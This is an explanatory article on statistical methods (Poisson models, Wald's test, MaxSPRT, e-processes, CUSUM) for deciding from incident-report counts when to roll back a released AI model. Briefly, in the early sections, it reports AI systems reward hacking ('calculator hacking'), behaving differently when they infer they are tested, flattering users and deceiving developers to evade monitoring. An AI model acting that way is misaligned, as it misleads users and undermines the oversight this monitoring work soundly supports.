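# Statistical monitoring of incident reports to decide when to roll back a released AI model

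## Reports, exposure and the decision to roll back

Statistical monitoring of incident reports is a way of deciding whether complaints about a released AI model have become frequent enough to justify withdrawing it. An incident report is a record, from a user, a member of staff, an automated monitor or the press, that a model caused or nearly caused harm. A popular model attracts some reports even when nothing is wrong, so a developer needs to set a rule in advance for distinguishing ordinary variation in reports from a real fault. Withdrawal usually means a rollback, in which the developer replaces the released model with an earlier version, but it can also mean removal without a replacement. Many of the methods come from drug regulators, who faced the same problem long before AI developers did.

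### Why tests before release miss some harms

Testing does stop some models from being released. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But a test is likely to miss harms that are rare relative to its size. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale as a reason benchmarks and small beta tests miss failures, even when the test questions resemble real use.

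Test questions often do not resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that test suites cover too few of the things people do with a model and lean towards deliberately difficult prompts. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. The team tried to avoid these problems by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the unreleased model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (finding a shortcut to a good score in training), predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the rate after release was 35.2. The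 team set its detection limit for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. At 10 million conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 300 times daily.

Other harms cannot appear in a test. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) mention harmful interactions with other systems, unanticipated misuse, and damage that builds up slowly. The tested model may also change after release, since developers ship updates and users find ways to extend its abilities.

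### Where reports come from

Official bodies and databases disagree about what an AI incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both alleged harms and near misses. The European Union's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to harm that has happened, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law SB 53 also covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, before anyone is harmed. It is also unsettled whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. A statistical rule can use almost any of these definitions, provided that the definition stays the same from day to day and each affected conversation counts separately. If a developer widens its definition during monitoring, reports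 will rise even though the model has not changed.

Users supply the most direct signal, through a thumbs-down button, a feedback command or a call to customer support. Staff report what they notice, and some companies pay outside researchers bounties for finding flaws. Automated filters screen prompts and replies in real time, slower classifiers recheck what the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for patterns the faster tools missed. Reports also come from outside the company, through press stories and public databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news media. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six clearly described a channel for reports and eight a bounty programme, though the companies may do more in practice than they publish.

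Microsoft has still needed human reports alongside its automated monitors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, including those of the service through which customers use OpenAI's GPT models. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services and an equal number from other cloud services. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Sidhu and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of gaps in automated coverage.

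Part of the difference reflects young products, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A typical monitor in the study raises an incident when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. Such a monitor misses wrong or inappropriate answers that a model returns promptly, and users often reported those cases themselves. Human reports were false alarms less often than monitor reports were (6.6% against 11.0%). The study is a limited guide to harm because it covers one company and because bad output made up only 14.5% of the severe incidents that the team read closely. The rest were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services.

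Human reports are also hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Staff could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persisted, and found three infrastructure faults that had got past the company's evaluations and its trial releases to small groups of users. The earliest fault had begun on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described much the same difficulty in the spring of 2026. The complaints in both cases concerned quality rather than harm, but a developer watching for harm must also detect a modest rise in reports against their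 normal variation.

### What a developer can do

An alarm occurs when a monitoring statistic crosses its threshold. The developer then has to decide how to respond. O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early list of options, which they called deployment corrections: restrictions on particular users, frequency of use, features and kinds of use, and finally shutdown. Developers can combine these. For a newly released model, it helps to rank the options by how much they take away from users.

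The mildest option is to change the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic removed an instruction to keep answers short, which it had introduced four days earlier. Weeks of earlier testing had found no problem, but one of a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. A developer can also restrict a feature, for example by switching off web browsing or filtering certain outputs, without changing the rest of the model.

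A partial rollback returns some users, regions or products to the earlier version. Chen and colleagues describe a fault that engineers fixed by restoring an earlier inference engine, the software that runs the model, for users in specific regions. A full rollback returns everyone to the earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026). The last resort is to withdraw the model without replacing it, which may be necessary when nobody knows whether the earlier version has the same fault. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because the model made things up.

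Engineers roll back software routinely. In the Microsoft data, rollbacks resolved 15.2% of the severe incidents, although these reversed changes to code and configuration rather than whole models. Withdrawing a model that other businesses have built products on is more serious. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break those products and drive customers to competitors, and that in some industries it could cost lives. They therefore advise developers to agree on fallback systems with safety-critical customers and to set thresholds for action beforehand. In one of their examples, the developer would move all but safety-critical users to the previous model if there were proof that someone had used the current one to design a dangerous new pathogen. A single report is enough in that case, whereas statistical rules are for detecting a rise in harms that a developer already expects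 at some low rate. All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model, since nobody can recall a model whose files are already public.

### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports that a developer should expect is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use that could have produced a harm, measured in, for example, conversations, users or hours of agent work. The harm rate is the probability of a harm per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the probability that a harm leads to a report.

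Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, built a model of this kind for medicines, where trials before approval are likewise too small and too short to reveal rare effects. They illustrate it with an invented painkiller. A million courses of treatment cause 5,000 episodes of internal bleeding, a harm rate of 0.5%, and 8% of the episodes are reported, so the regulator receives 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.08 = 400 reports. Doubling the number of courses, the harm rate or the share of episodes reported would each produce 800 reports, but only a higher harm rate would mean that the drug had become more dangerous.

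The reports alone also understate how common the harm is. Dividing 400 reports by a million treatments gives 0.04%, about a twelfth of the true rate, and Caster and colleagues treat this figure as a lower limit on the risk. The underestimate matters less for a rollback decision, because the developer mainly wants to know whether harm has increased. If the reporting probability holds steady, a 50% rise in reports per conversation means a 50% rise in the harm rate, whatever the true level. However, the reporting probability differs between kinds of harm. In the painkiller example, people report 8% of bleeding episodes but only 2% of adverse episodes in general, so it is safer to count each kind separately.

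The identity also assumes that each harm produces at most one report and that each report describes something that happened. Caster and colleagues consider duplicates and misdiagnoses a real but generally manageable problem in drug safety. The problem may be less manageable for a chatbot, because thousands of people can pass on the same screenshot.

Exposure is the easiest of the three factors for a developer to measure, but outsiders seldom have the data. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that public records of AI failures rarely include exposure, so they give counts of failures rather than rates. In their example of 479 occasions when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode, the four manufacturers rank differently by total count than by count per mile.

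### How much a count varies by chance

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day. Its baseline rate, the number of incident reports expected per unit of exposure when nothing is wrong with the model, is 2 per million conversations, or 20 reports a day. There might be 20 harms per million conversations, of which people report 10%, though the developer would know neither number. If a fault raised the harm rate by half, reports would rise to 30 a day. They would also rise to 30 if use grew to 15 million conversations a day, or if press coverage led people to report 15% of harms, even though the model would be as safe as before.

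Even when all three factors stay constant, the daily count moves around. The simplest model of this movement is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when a great many independent occasions each carry a small chance of one. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k reports is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is the square root of λ. With 20 expected reports it is about 4.5, and on roughly 19 days in 20 the count falls between 12 and 29. With 30 expected reports the corresponding range is 20 to 41. A day with exactly 25 reports has a probability of 4.5% if the model is sound and 5.1% if it is faulty, so it tells the developer almost nothing.

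Drug safety reviewers use the same reasoning. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given the background rate and the extent of exposure. In the example, a sound model produces 30 or more reports on 2.2% of days.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, which concerns the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions, instead uses a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the additional spread. In the self-driving data, the variance was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to it for two other firms. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra spread, an apparent improvement at Waymo was no longer distinguishable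 from chance. Reports about a chatbot could well cluster too, for instance when many users try a prompt they have seen fail online. If the variance were three times the Poisson value, a day with 30 reports would be 1.3 standard deviations above the baseline instead of 2.2, and a developer relying on the Poisson model would raise too many alarms.

Suppose the developer nevertheless trusts the Poisson model and raises an alarm on any day with 30 or more reports. An alarm is false if the harm rate has not risen. Under this rule, a sound AI model would trigger a false alarm about every 46 days. (The 11.0% in the Microsoft study is instead the share of recorded incidents that proved false, which depends on how often real faults occur as well as on the rule.) A false alarm leads to a false rollback only if the developer then withdraws the sound model.

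The detection delay is the time, or the exposure, between the start of a fault and the alarm. While the fault is present, each day has a 52% chance of reaching the 30 reports that trigger the alarm, so the alarm takes about two days on average. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but the delay longer. If one in ten harms is reported, each day of delay means 100 additional harms.

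## Testing whether a new release is worse, with a check every day

A developer that has just replaced one version of a model with another will first want to know whether the new version has been worse than the old one since its first day. The old version supplies the baseline rate, and each day of use adds evidence on the same question. In the hypothetical service, the baseline is 20 reports a day, and the developer fears a fault that would raise the figure to 30. (Faults that begin some time after release need a different rule.)

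If the developer applies an ordinary significance test to the running total of reports every evening, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. The test raises an alarm if a sound model would produce so high a total less than 5% of the time. The alarm would come at 29 reports on the first evening and at about 640 after 30 days, when the expected total is 600. This rule keeps the false-alarm probability of each test to at most 5%, but a false alarm on any one day is enough to put a sound model at risk.

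### Why a repeated 5% test fails

In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how quickly the chance of at least one false positive grows with repeated looks at the data. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives their figures for normally distributed data: 19.4% after 10 looks, 24.8% after 20, 32.0% after 50 and 37.4% after 100. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer series, which reaches 53% after 1,000 looks and 100% if the looks never end. A developer who ran the test every day for 100 days would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of wrongly concluding that the new release is worse.

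The risk would grow even faster if each check used new data. A hundred independent 5% tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. Successive totals share most of their reports, so their test results tend to be similar. But the total still drifts by chance, and over an unlimited period it will eventually cross any limit set at a fixed number of standard deviations. Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace it to William Feller, who noticed it in research on extrasensory perception, and to Francis Anscombe, who called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

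Armitage's figures are lower when each observation is a simple preference for one of two treatments, at 5.5% after 10 pairs of patients and 22.7% after 100, partly because the first few pairs are too few to reach significance. Repeated checks can also produce many false positives with Bayesian methods. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data. When they stopped the trial as soon as the estimated probability that the treatment worked passed 97.5%, they declared a useless treatment effective about 13.5% of the time.

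One remedy is to make each test stricter. Pocock calculated that keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a significance level of 1.58% at each of five looks, 1.06% at each of ten, or 0.75% at each of twenty. The developer must then fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward because they may not know how long the model will stay in service. A sequential test is a more direct remedy because the developer can check it repeatedly without exceeding its stated false-alarm probability.

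### Wald's test

Abraham Wald devised the best-known sequential test for inspecting munitions during the Second World War. Wartime secrecy delayed its publication until Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test compares two specific explanations of the data. Suppose that a sound model produces μ reports a day on average and a faulty one produces r times as many. Dividing the Poisson probability of x reports from the faulty model by the probability of x reports from the sound one cancels the factorials and gives the likelihood ratio:

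likelihood ratio = rˣ e^(−(r−1)μ)

The ratio is above 1 when the fault explains the count better. If the days are independent, the developer can multiply their ratios together, or, more conveniently, add their logarithms. The log-likelihood ratio for a single day is

x ln(r) − (r − 1)μ

With μ = 20 and r = 1.5, the score changes by x·ln(1.5) − 10 each day. Each report adds about 0.405 points, so the score rises on days with 25 or more reports and falls on days with fewer.

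Wald's original test has two thresholds. The inspector rejects the batch if the score reaches the upper one, and accepts it and moves on to the next if the score reaches the lower one. A developer will keep watching a released model anyway, so they can drop the lower threshold. To limit the false-alarm probability to α, they raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. For α = 5%, this is a ratio of 20, or a score of ln(20) ≈ 3.0. If the model really does produce 30 reports a day, the score is certain to reach this threshold eventually.

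Suppose that users file 27 reports on the first day and 31 on the second. The first day adds 27 × 0.405 − 10 = 0.95. The second adds 2.57, which takes the score to 3.52 and triggers the alarm. The two counts together are about 34 times as probable under the fault as under the baseline. (The odds that the model is faulty also depend on how likely a fault seemed before release.)

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the model, however often the developer checks. While the model is sound, the average value of 1.5ˣ is e^10, so each day's likelihood ratio, 1.5ˣe^(−10), averages exactly 1. The running product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and reinvests everything in fair bets. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average outcome above one dollar. A gambler who plans to stop at $20 can therefore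 get there at most one time in 20, because otherwise those wins alone would push the average above one dollar. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

If the fault is present, the score rises by 30 × 0.405 − 10 = 2.16 points a day on average, so the expected detection delay is about 3.0/2.16 ≈ 1.4 days. The true average is a little over two days, because the developer checks only once a day and a single bad day can carry the score well past the threshold of 3.0. The estimate ignores this overshoot. Raising an alarm on any day with 30 or more reports was about as fast, but that rule produced a false alarm every 46 days, whereas Wald's test has at most a 5% chance of ever producing one.

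Overshoot also makes the test stricter than necessary. In the example, the actual chance of a false alarm is only about 1.5%. Fischer and Ramdas speed up the test by capping the running ratio at 20 and then multiplying each day's ratio by the largest factor that keeps its average at 1 under the baseline. On the first day of the example, the factor is about 1.35, which lowers the count needed for an alarm from 33 to 32. The adjusted test never raises an alarm later than the original does, but the gain in this example is small.

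When the assumptions of Wald's test hold and its thresholds are exact, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects the specified fault sooner on average. However, the developer has to specify the fault. If a fault raised reports by only 20%, to 24 a day, a score designed for a 50% increase would fall by about 0.27 points a day, and the test might never raise an alarm. If the score is designed for a 20% increase instead, the expected delay is about eight days for a 20% increase and rises only from 1.4 days to 2.0 for a 50% increase, again ignoring overshoot. A developer who can name the smallest increase that would justify a rollback should therefore design the test for that increase.

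### When the size of the increase is unknown

Drug and vaccine regulators seldom know what increase to look for. For this reason they often use the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, in which the data determine the size of the increase. Kulldorff and Silva (2015) set out the method in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. If c is the number of reports since release and μ is now the total expected over the same period, the increase that best fits the data is simply c/μ. Putting this value into Wald's formula gives

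score = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

whenever c is above μ, and zero otherwise. In the example, the score is 1.10 after the first day (27 reports against 20) and 3.55 after the second (58 against 40).

The second figure is slightly higher than Wald's 3.52 because the test uses the increase that gives the highest score. Since that increase is chosen after seeing the data, Ville's inequality no longer applies and a threshold of 3.0 would be too low. Chance would eventually carry the score past any fixed threshold, so the developer must decide in advance when to stop monitoring, expressed as a total number of expected reports, T. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the exact threshold for each T. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, it is 3.63 for T = 20, 4.07 for T = 200 and 4.32 for T = 1,000. If the developer plans to monitor for ten days, or 200 expected reports, the score of 3.55 on the second day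 is still below the threshold.

For a 50% increase and T = 200, the MaxSPRT is almost certain to raise an alarm, and on average it does so when the expected count reaches 33. In the example, this takes 1.65 days of use if the developer checks after every report. Wald's test, checked equally often and designed for exactly this increase, would take about 1.5 days. Not knowing the size of the increase therefore delays the alarm by only about 0.15 days on average in this case.

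Stopping too early is a more serious mistake. The test would detect a 50% increase only 45% of the time if surveillance ended after one day (T = 20), compared with 80% after two and a half days and 98% after five. Setting a later end date delays the alarm only slightly. When reports double, raising T from 50 to 200 increases the average expected count at the alarm from 8.9 to 9.6. Kulldorff and Silva similarly argue that, for medicines, extending a running monitoring system is inexpensive, while every week of delay exposes more people to the harm.

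If the threshold is checked after every report, with T = 200, a single report in the first 27 seconds after release would trigger the alarm. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend ignoring the threshold until three to six reports have arrived. Early flukes then use up none of the false-alarm probability, so the threshold can be lower afterwards. With T = 20 and a doubled rate, requiring six reports instead of one raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 94.8% and slightly shortens the average delay. The precaution matters mostly for rare harms, because the example service receives six reports within hours.

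### Dividing the false-alarm probability between looks

A developer who doesn't want to treat all days alike can use alpha spending, named after the symbol for the false-alarm probability. The developer decides in advance how much of the 5% to use at each look, then sets each look's threshold so that the total risk of a false alarm so far stays within the plan.

Silva and Maro (2026) work through a small example with two looks in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. Investigators compare the four weeks after a vaccination with the following eight weeks. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period. The plan allows a 2.5% risk of a false alarm at the first look, by which time four events have occurred. Three or more of the four would fall in the first period by chance 11.1% of the time, which is over the limit, so the threshold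 has to be all four, which has a probability of 1.2%. By the second look, seven events have occurred, and a threshold of five brings the total risk to 4.9%, just under the total allowed.

The same method works for daily counts. If the developer of the example service divided the 5% equally among ten daily looks, the first day's threshold would be 33 reports, which a sound model reaches 0.47% of the time. Using more of the 5% on early looks catches severe faults sooner but leaves less for later looks, when enough reports have accumulated to reveal a modest increase. The calculation also assumes that past counts don't change, so later corrections to reports can make it wrong.

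### When the baseline is uncertain

Both Wald's test and the MaxSPRT treat the expected count μ as exact. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) notes that the Poisson form of the MaxSPRT takes the background rate as "known with certainty". But a developer can only estimate that rate, usually from the previous version. If the 20 reports a day in the example came from ten days of use, the estimate would be based on 200 reports, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 17 and 23 a day.

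If the true baseline were 22 reports a day, 10% above the assumed 20, the upper limit on the false-alarm probability in Wald's test would rise from 5% to about 19%. Longer monitoring makes the problem worse. After 50 days, a sound model would have produced about 1,100 reports against an expected 1,000, giving a MaxSPRT score of 4.84. That exceeds the threshold of 4.32 for T = 1,000, so the test would probably flag the model as worse when it isn't.

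The conditional MaxSPRT allows for this uncertainty. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, describe how it treats the old and new periods as two samples, each with its own chance variation. It compares two explanations: that both periods share one rate, or that the new period has a higher one. If the old version produced c reports and the new one k, the score is

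c ln(old rate / pooled rate) + k ln(new rate / pooled rate)

where the pooled rate is the total number of reports divided by the total exposure. With ten days of history, the pooled rate in the example is 258 reports over 12 days, or 21.5 a day. The score after the second day is then 2.89, compared with 3.55 when the baseline was treated as exact. With 50 days of history it would be 3.40. The conditional test has thresholds of its own, so these scores show how the evidence weakens rather than whether an alarm would follow.

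Silva and Maro prefer the conditional test when the historical group is less than five times as large as the planned surveillance group. A developer planning ten days of surveillance would therefore want at least 50 days of comparable use of the old version before relying on the simpler test. The conditional test corrects only for chance error in the baseline. If people have become more willing to report harm since the old version, the extra reports will still make the new version look worse.

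### Tests with no fixed end

A developer may not know how long a model will stay in service, or may want to extend monitoring because the results look worrying. E-processes are designed for this situation. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is sound, no matter when the developer stops monitoring. By Ville's inequality, the e-process for a sound model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process because the developer chooses the size of the increase before seeing the data. The maximized ratio is not an e-process, because it uses the size that best fits the data.

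A developer can divide the initial stake between many possible increases instead of choosing one after seeing the reports. In the gambling comparison, the developer bets part of the dollar on a 10% increase, part on a 50% increase, and so on. Bets on the wrong increases lose money, but those near the right one grow fast enough to make up for the losses.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a convenient formula for this. Both worked at Netflix, and their motivation was to detect a rise in customer support calls or crash reports after a software change. Their main application compares two groups of users, but they begin with a single stream of reports whose expected count is known. They spread the stake over possible multiples of the baseline according to a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive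 numbers. It has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/φ, so a larger φ puts more of the stake on small changes. If n reports have arrived and L were expected, the total evidence is

M = [φ^φ / (φ + L)^(φ+n)] × [Γ(φ + n) / Γ(φ)] × e^L

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With φ = 1 the formula reduces to

M = n! e^L / (1 + L)^(n+1)

The alarm is triggered when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. In the example, M is 0.50 after the first day and 3.9 after the second. Much of the stake was placed on outcomes that did not happen, including falls in the number of reports. Setting φ = 10 concentrates the stake on smaller changes and raises M after the second day to 7.0, still below 20. A third day with 30 reports would trigger the alarm with either setting.

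The slow start matters less as monitoring goes on. Lindon and Kallus proved that, if the average rate settles at a new level, the logarithm of M eventually grows as fast as if the developer had known that level from the beginning. At 30 reports a day, it grows by 2.16 points a day, the same as in Wald's test. With a 20% increase, which a Wald test designed for a 50% increase might never detect, it grows by about 0.38 points a day and raises an alarm after roughly two weeks.

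### Choosing between the tests

The table compares the tests on the example counts of 27 and 31 reports, with a false-alarm probability of 5%. The MaxSPRT row uses T = 200, the conditional row adds ten days of history, and the last row uses φ = 1.

| Test | What the developer must know or choose | What it guarantees | Result after two days | Main cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test without a lower threshold | Exact baseline and size of increase | At most 5% false alarms, with no time limit | Score 3.52, threshold 3.00: alarm | May miss increases much smaller than the chosen one |
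| MaxSPRT | Exact baseline and end of surveillance | 5% over the planned period | Score 3.55, threshold 4.07: alarm needs 26 reports on day three | Slightly slower than a correctly designed Wald test |
| Conditional MaxSPRT | Reports and exposure for the old version, and end of surveillance | 5% over the planned period, allowing for chance error in the baseline | Score 2.89, separate threshold | Needs more reports when the history is short |
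| Gamma mixture | Exact baseline and φ | At most 5% false alarms, with no time limit | ln(M) 1.36, threshold 3.00: alarm needs 30 reports on day three | Slow start |

How much an e-process slows detection depends on how often the developer checks. In the simulated trial with 20 looks, Sokolova and Sokolov found that an e-process detected an effective treatment 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a test with thresholds calculated for exactly those 20 looks. When they monitored continuously, however, the e-process did better. They recommend conventional thresholds when the schedule is fixed in advance, and e-processes when people are likely to look often or at unplanned times. Incident monitoring usually belongs in the second category, because a worrying press story will lead a developer to check the figures regardless of the schedule. Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that an e-process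 designed for an effect much larger or smaller than the real one may have little chance of detecting it, so a developer should test the choice of φ in simulations before release.

None of these guarantees holds if reports cluster more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If the variance of the daily count were three times its mean, the chance that Wald's test would ever wrongly flag a sound model as worse in the example would rise from about 1.5% to roughly 15%. A developer should therefore first measure how much the old version's daily counts vary and, if they vary too much for a Poisson distribution, base the likelihood ratio on a distribution with more spread, such as the negative binomial.

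## Detecting a harm that begins after release

A model that was sound at release can develop a fault long afterward. Its developer may rewrite the system prompt, connect a new tool or introduce an error into the software that runs it, and users may discover a harmful use that nobody had tried. Anthropic's investigations of August 2025 and spring 2026 both concerned models already in use. The developer therefore has to detect a rise in reports without knowing when or whether it will begin.

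### Why a test that starts at release reacts slowly

Wald's test checks for a fault that has been present since the first day, so every good month is evidence against one and lowers the score. In the example service, a sound model changes the score by 20 × 0.405 − 10 = −1.89 points a day on average, reaching about −170 after 90 days. If a fault then raises reports to 30 a day, the score climbs by 2.16 points a day. It takes about 79 days to return to zero and another day or two to reach the threshold of 3.0. At 100 additional harms a day, about 8,000 would occur during the delay.

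The MaxSPRT does better because its score cannot fall below zero. But it still compares all the reports since release with the number expected over the same period. After 90 normal days the expected number is 1,800, so the test takes about two weeks to detect an increase of ten reports a day. The developer could restart the test every month, but each restart would discard the evidence of any fault that had just begun.

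### The CUSUM

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a better solution in 1954 for use in industrial inspection. In the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, the developer adds up daily log-likelihood ratios as in Wald's test, but sets the score back to zero whenever it turns negative:

new score = max(0, old score + x ln(r) − (r − 1)μ)

Here x is the day's count, μ is the baseline and r is the size of the increase the developer wants to detect. The table shows five days with μ = 20, r = 1.5 and a threshold of ln(1000) ≈ 6.9. The fault starts on the third day.

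| Day | Reports | Change in score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −2.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 3 (fault starts) | 31 | +2.57 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 28 | +1.35 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 33 | +3.38 | 7.30: alarm |

The alarm comes on the third day of the fault, and would have done so even if the fault had begun after a year of normal use.

The reset works because a running total without resets tends to fall while the model is sound and rise once it is faulty. Its lowest point is therefore close to the start of the fault, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. The CUSUM is the height of the total above its lowest point so far. The developer would get the same number by running a separate Wald test from every possible start date and keeping the highest score. After an alarm, the best-fitting start date (day 3 in the example) also suggests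 where to look for the cause. If a new system prompt went out that morning, the developer may only need to withdraw it.

The score is easier to read in units of reports. Each report adds one point, and between reports the score falls at (r − 1)/ln(r) times the baseline rate, stopping at zero. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (Laub, El Karoui and colleagues, 2021) uses this form to watch for surges in calls to a French insurer. For a 50% increase (r = 1.5) the multiplier is 1.23, so the example service's score falls by 24.7 reports a day, and the threshold of 6.9 becomes 17 reports. On the three faulty days the excess was 6.3, 3.3 and 8.3 reports, a total of 18, which is above the threshold.

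### How often a sound model sets off the alarm

A CUSUM cannot keep the lifetime probability of a false alarm at 5%. The score of a sound model keeps returning to zero, and each time it has another chance of climbing to the threshold, so a false alarm is certain over an unlimited period. The usual measure of false alarms is therefore the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. With daily checks, a threshold of ln(b) guarantees an average run length of at least b days, so the example threshold guarantees at least 1,000 days.

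The actual figure in the example is about 5,000 days, mainly because the score usually overshoots the threshold. The CUSUM detects a 50% increase in about four days on average. The simpler rule of raising an alarm on any day with 30 or more reports is a Shewhart chart, an older quality-control tool that uses only the latest observation. The developer would have to raise its limit to 36 reports to make false alarms rarer than one in 1,000 days, and detection would then take more than six days on average. The CUSUM is faster and less prone to false alarms because it combines evidence from several moderately bad days.

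The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an alternative that adds up the evidence for all possible start dates, whereas the CUSUM uses only the best one. Suppose that a new gambler arrives each morning with one dollar and bets it on a fault that begins that day. The gamblers' combined wealth is

new total = (old total + 1) × the day's likelihood ratio

In the example, the total over the first five days is 0.07, 0.36, 17.8, 72.7 and about 2,165. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm comes on the fifth day, as before. The gambler who arrived on the third morning then holds about $1,480 of the total, which equals e raised to the CUSUM score of 7.30.

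The comparison also explains the guarantee. While the model is sound, the bets are fair, so on average the gamblers together hold what they brought, one dollar for each day of monitoring. If they hold at least $1,000 at every alarm, the average time to a false alarm must be at least 1,000 days. The richest gambler never has more than the whole group, so at the same threshold a CUSUM never raises the alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts does. Its false alarms are also rarer, with an average run length of about 5,000 days with these thresholds, compared with about 3,400 for Shiryaev–Roberts.

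### The shortest possible delay

The detection delay depends partly on where the score happens to stand when the fault begins. The alarm will come sooner if the score is at 3 than if it is at zero. Gary Lorden's worst-case delay is the average delay after the least favourable start date and the least favourable earlier counts. For a CUSUM, the least favourable earlier counts are those that leave the score at zero. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak used a milder measure, which also takes the worst start date but averages over all the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred.

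A simple argument gives the approximate delay. During a fault the score rises each day by the average log-likelihood ratio, a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and that measures how much information one day provides. Starting from zero, the score therefore needs about

delay ≈ threshold ÷ information per day

For Poisson counts, the information per day is μ(r ln(r) − r + 1). With μ = 20 and r = 1.5, this is 2.16, so the estimated delay is about 6.9/2.16 ≈ 3.2 days. The true average is about four days, and the estimate is lower mostly because the formula ignores overshoot.

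Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that if a rule must have an average run length of at least γ, its worst-case delay cannot be much shorter than ln(γ) divided by the information per day, and that the CUSUM achieves this bound as γ becomes large. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM has exactly the shortest worst-case delay among all rules with the same average run length, even when γ is not large. Shiryaev–Roberts is not exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, but its delay exceeds Lorden's formula by no more than a constant as γ grows.

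These results require independent daily counts, with one known distribution before the change and another after it. Laub and colleagues describe an extension to rates that vary over time, such as calls to a call centre that is quiet on Saturdays. The CUSUM remains optimal for such rates if the delay and the run length are both measured in events instead of days. The developer must still predict the normal rate correctly, which is difficult when use of a model is growing.

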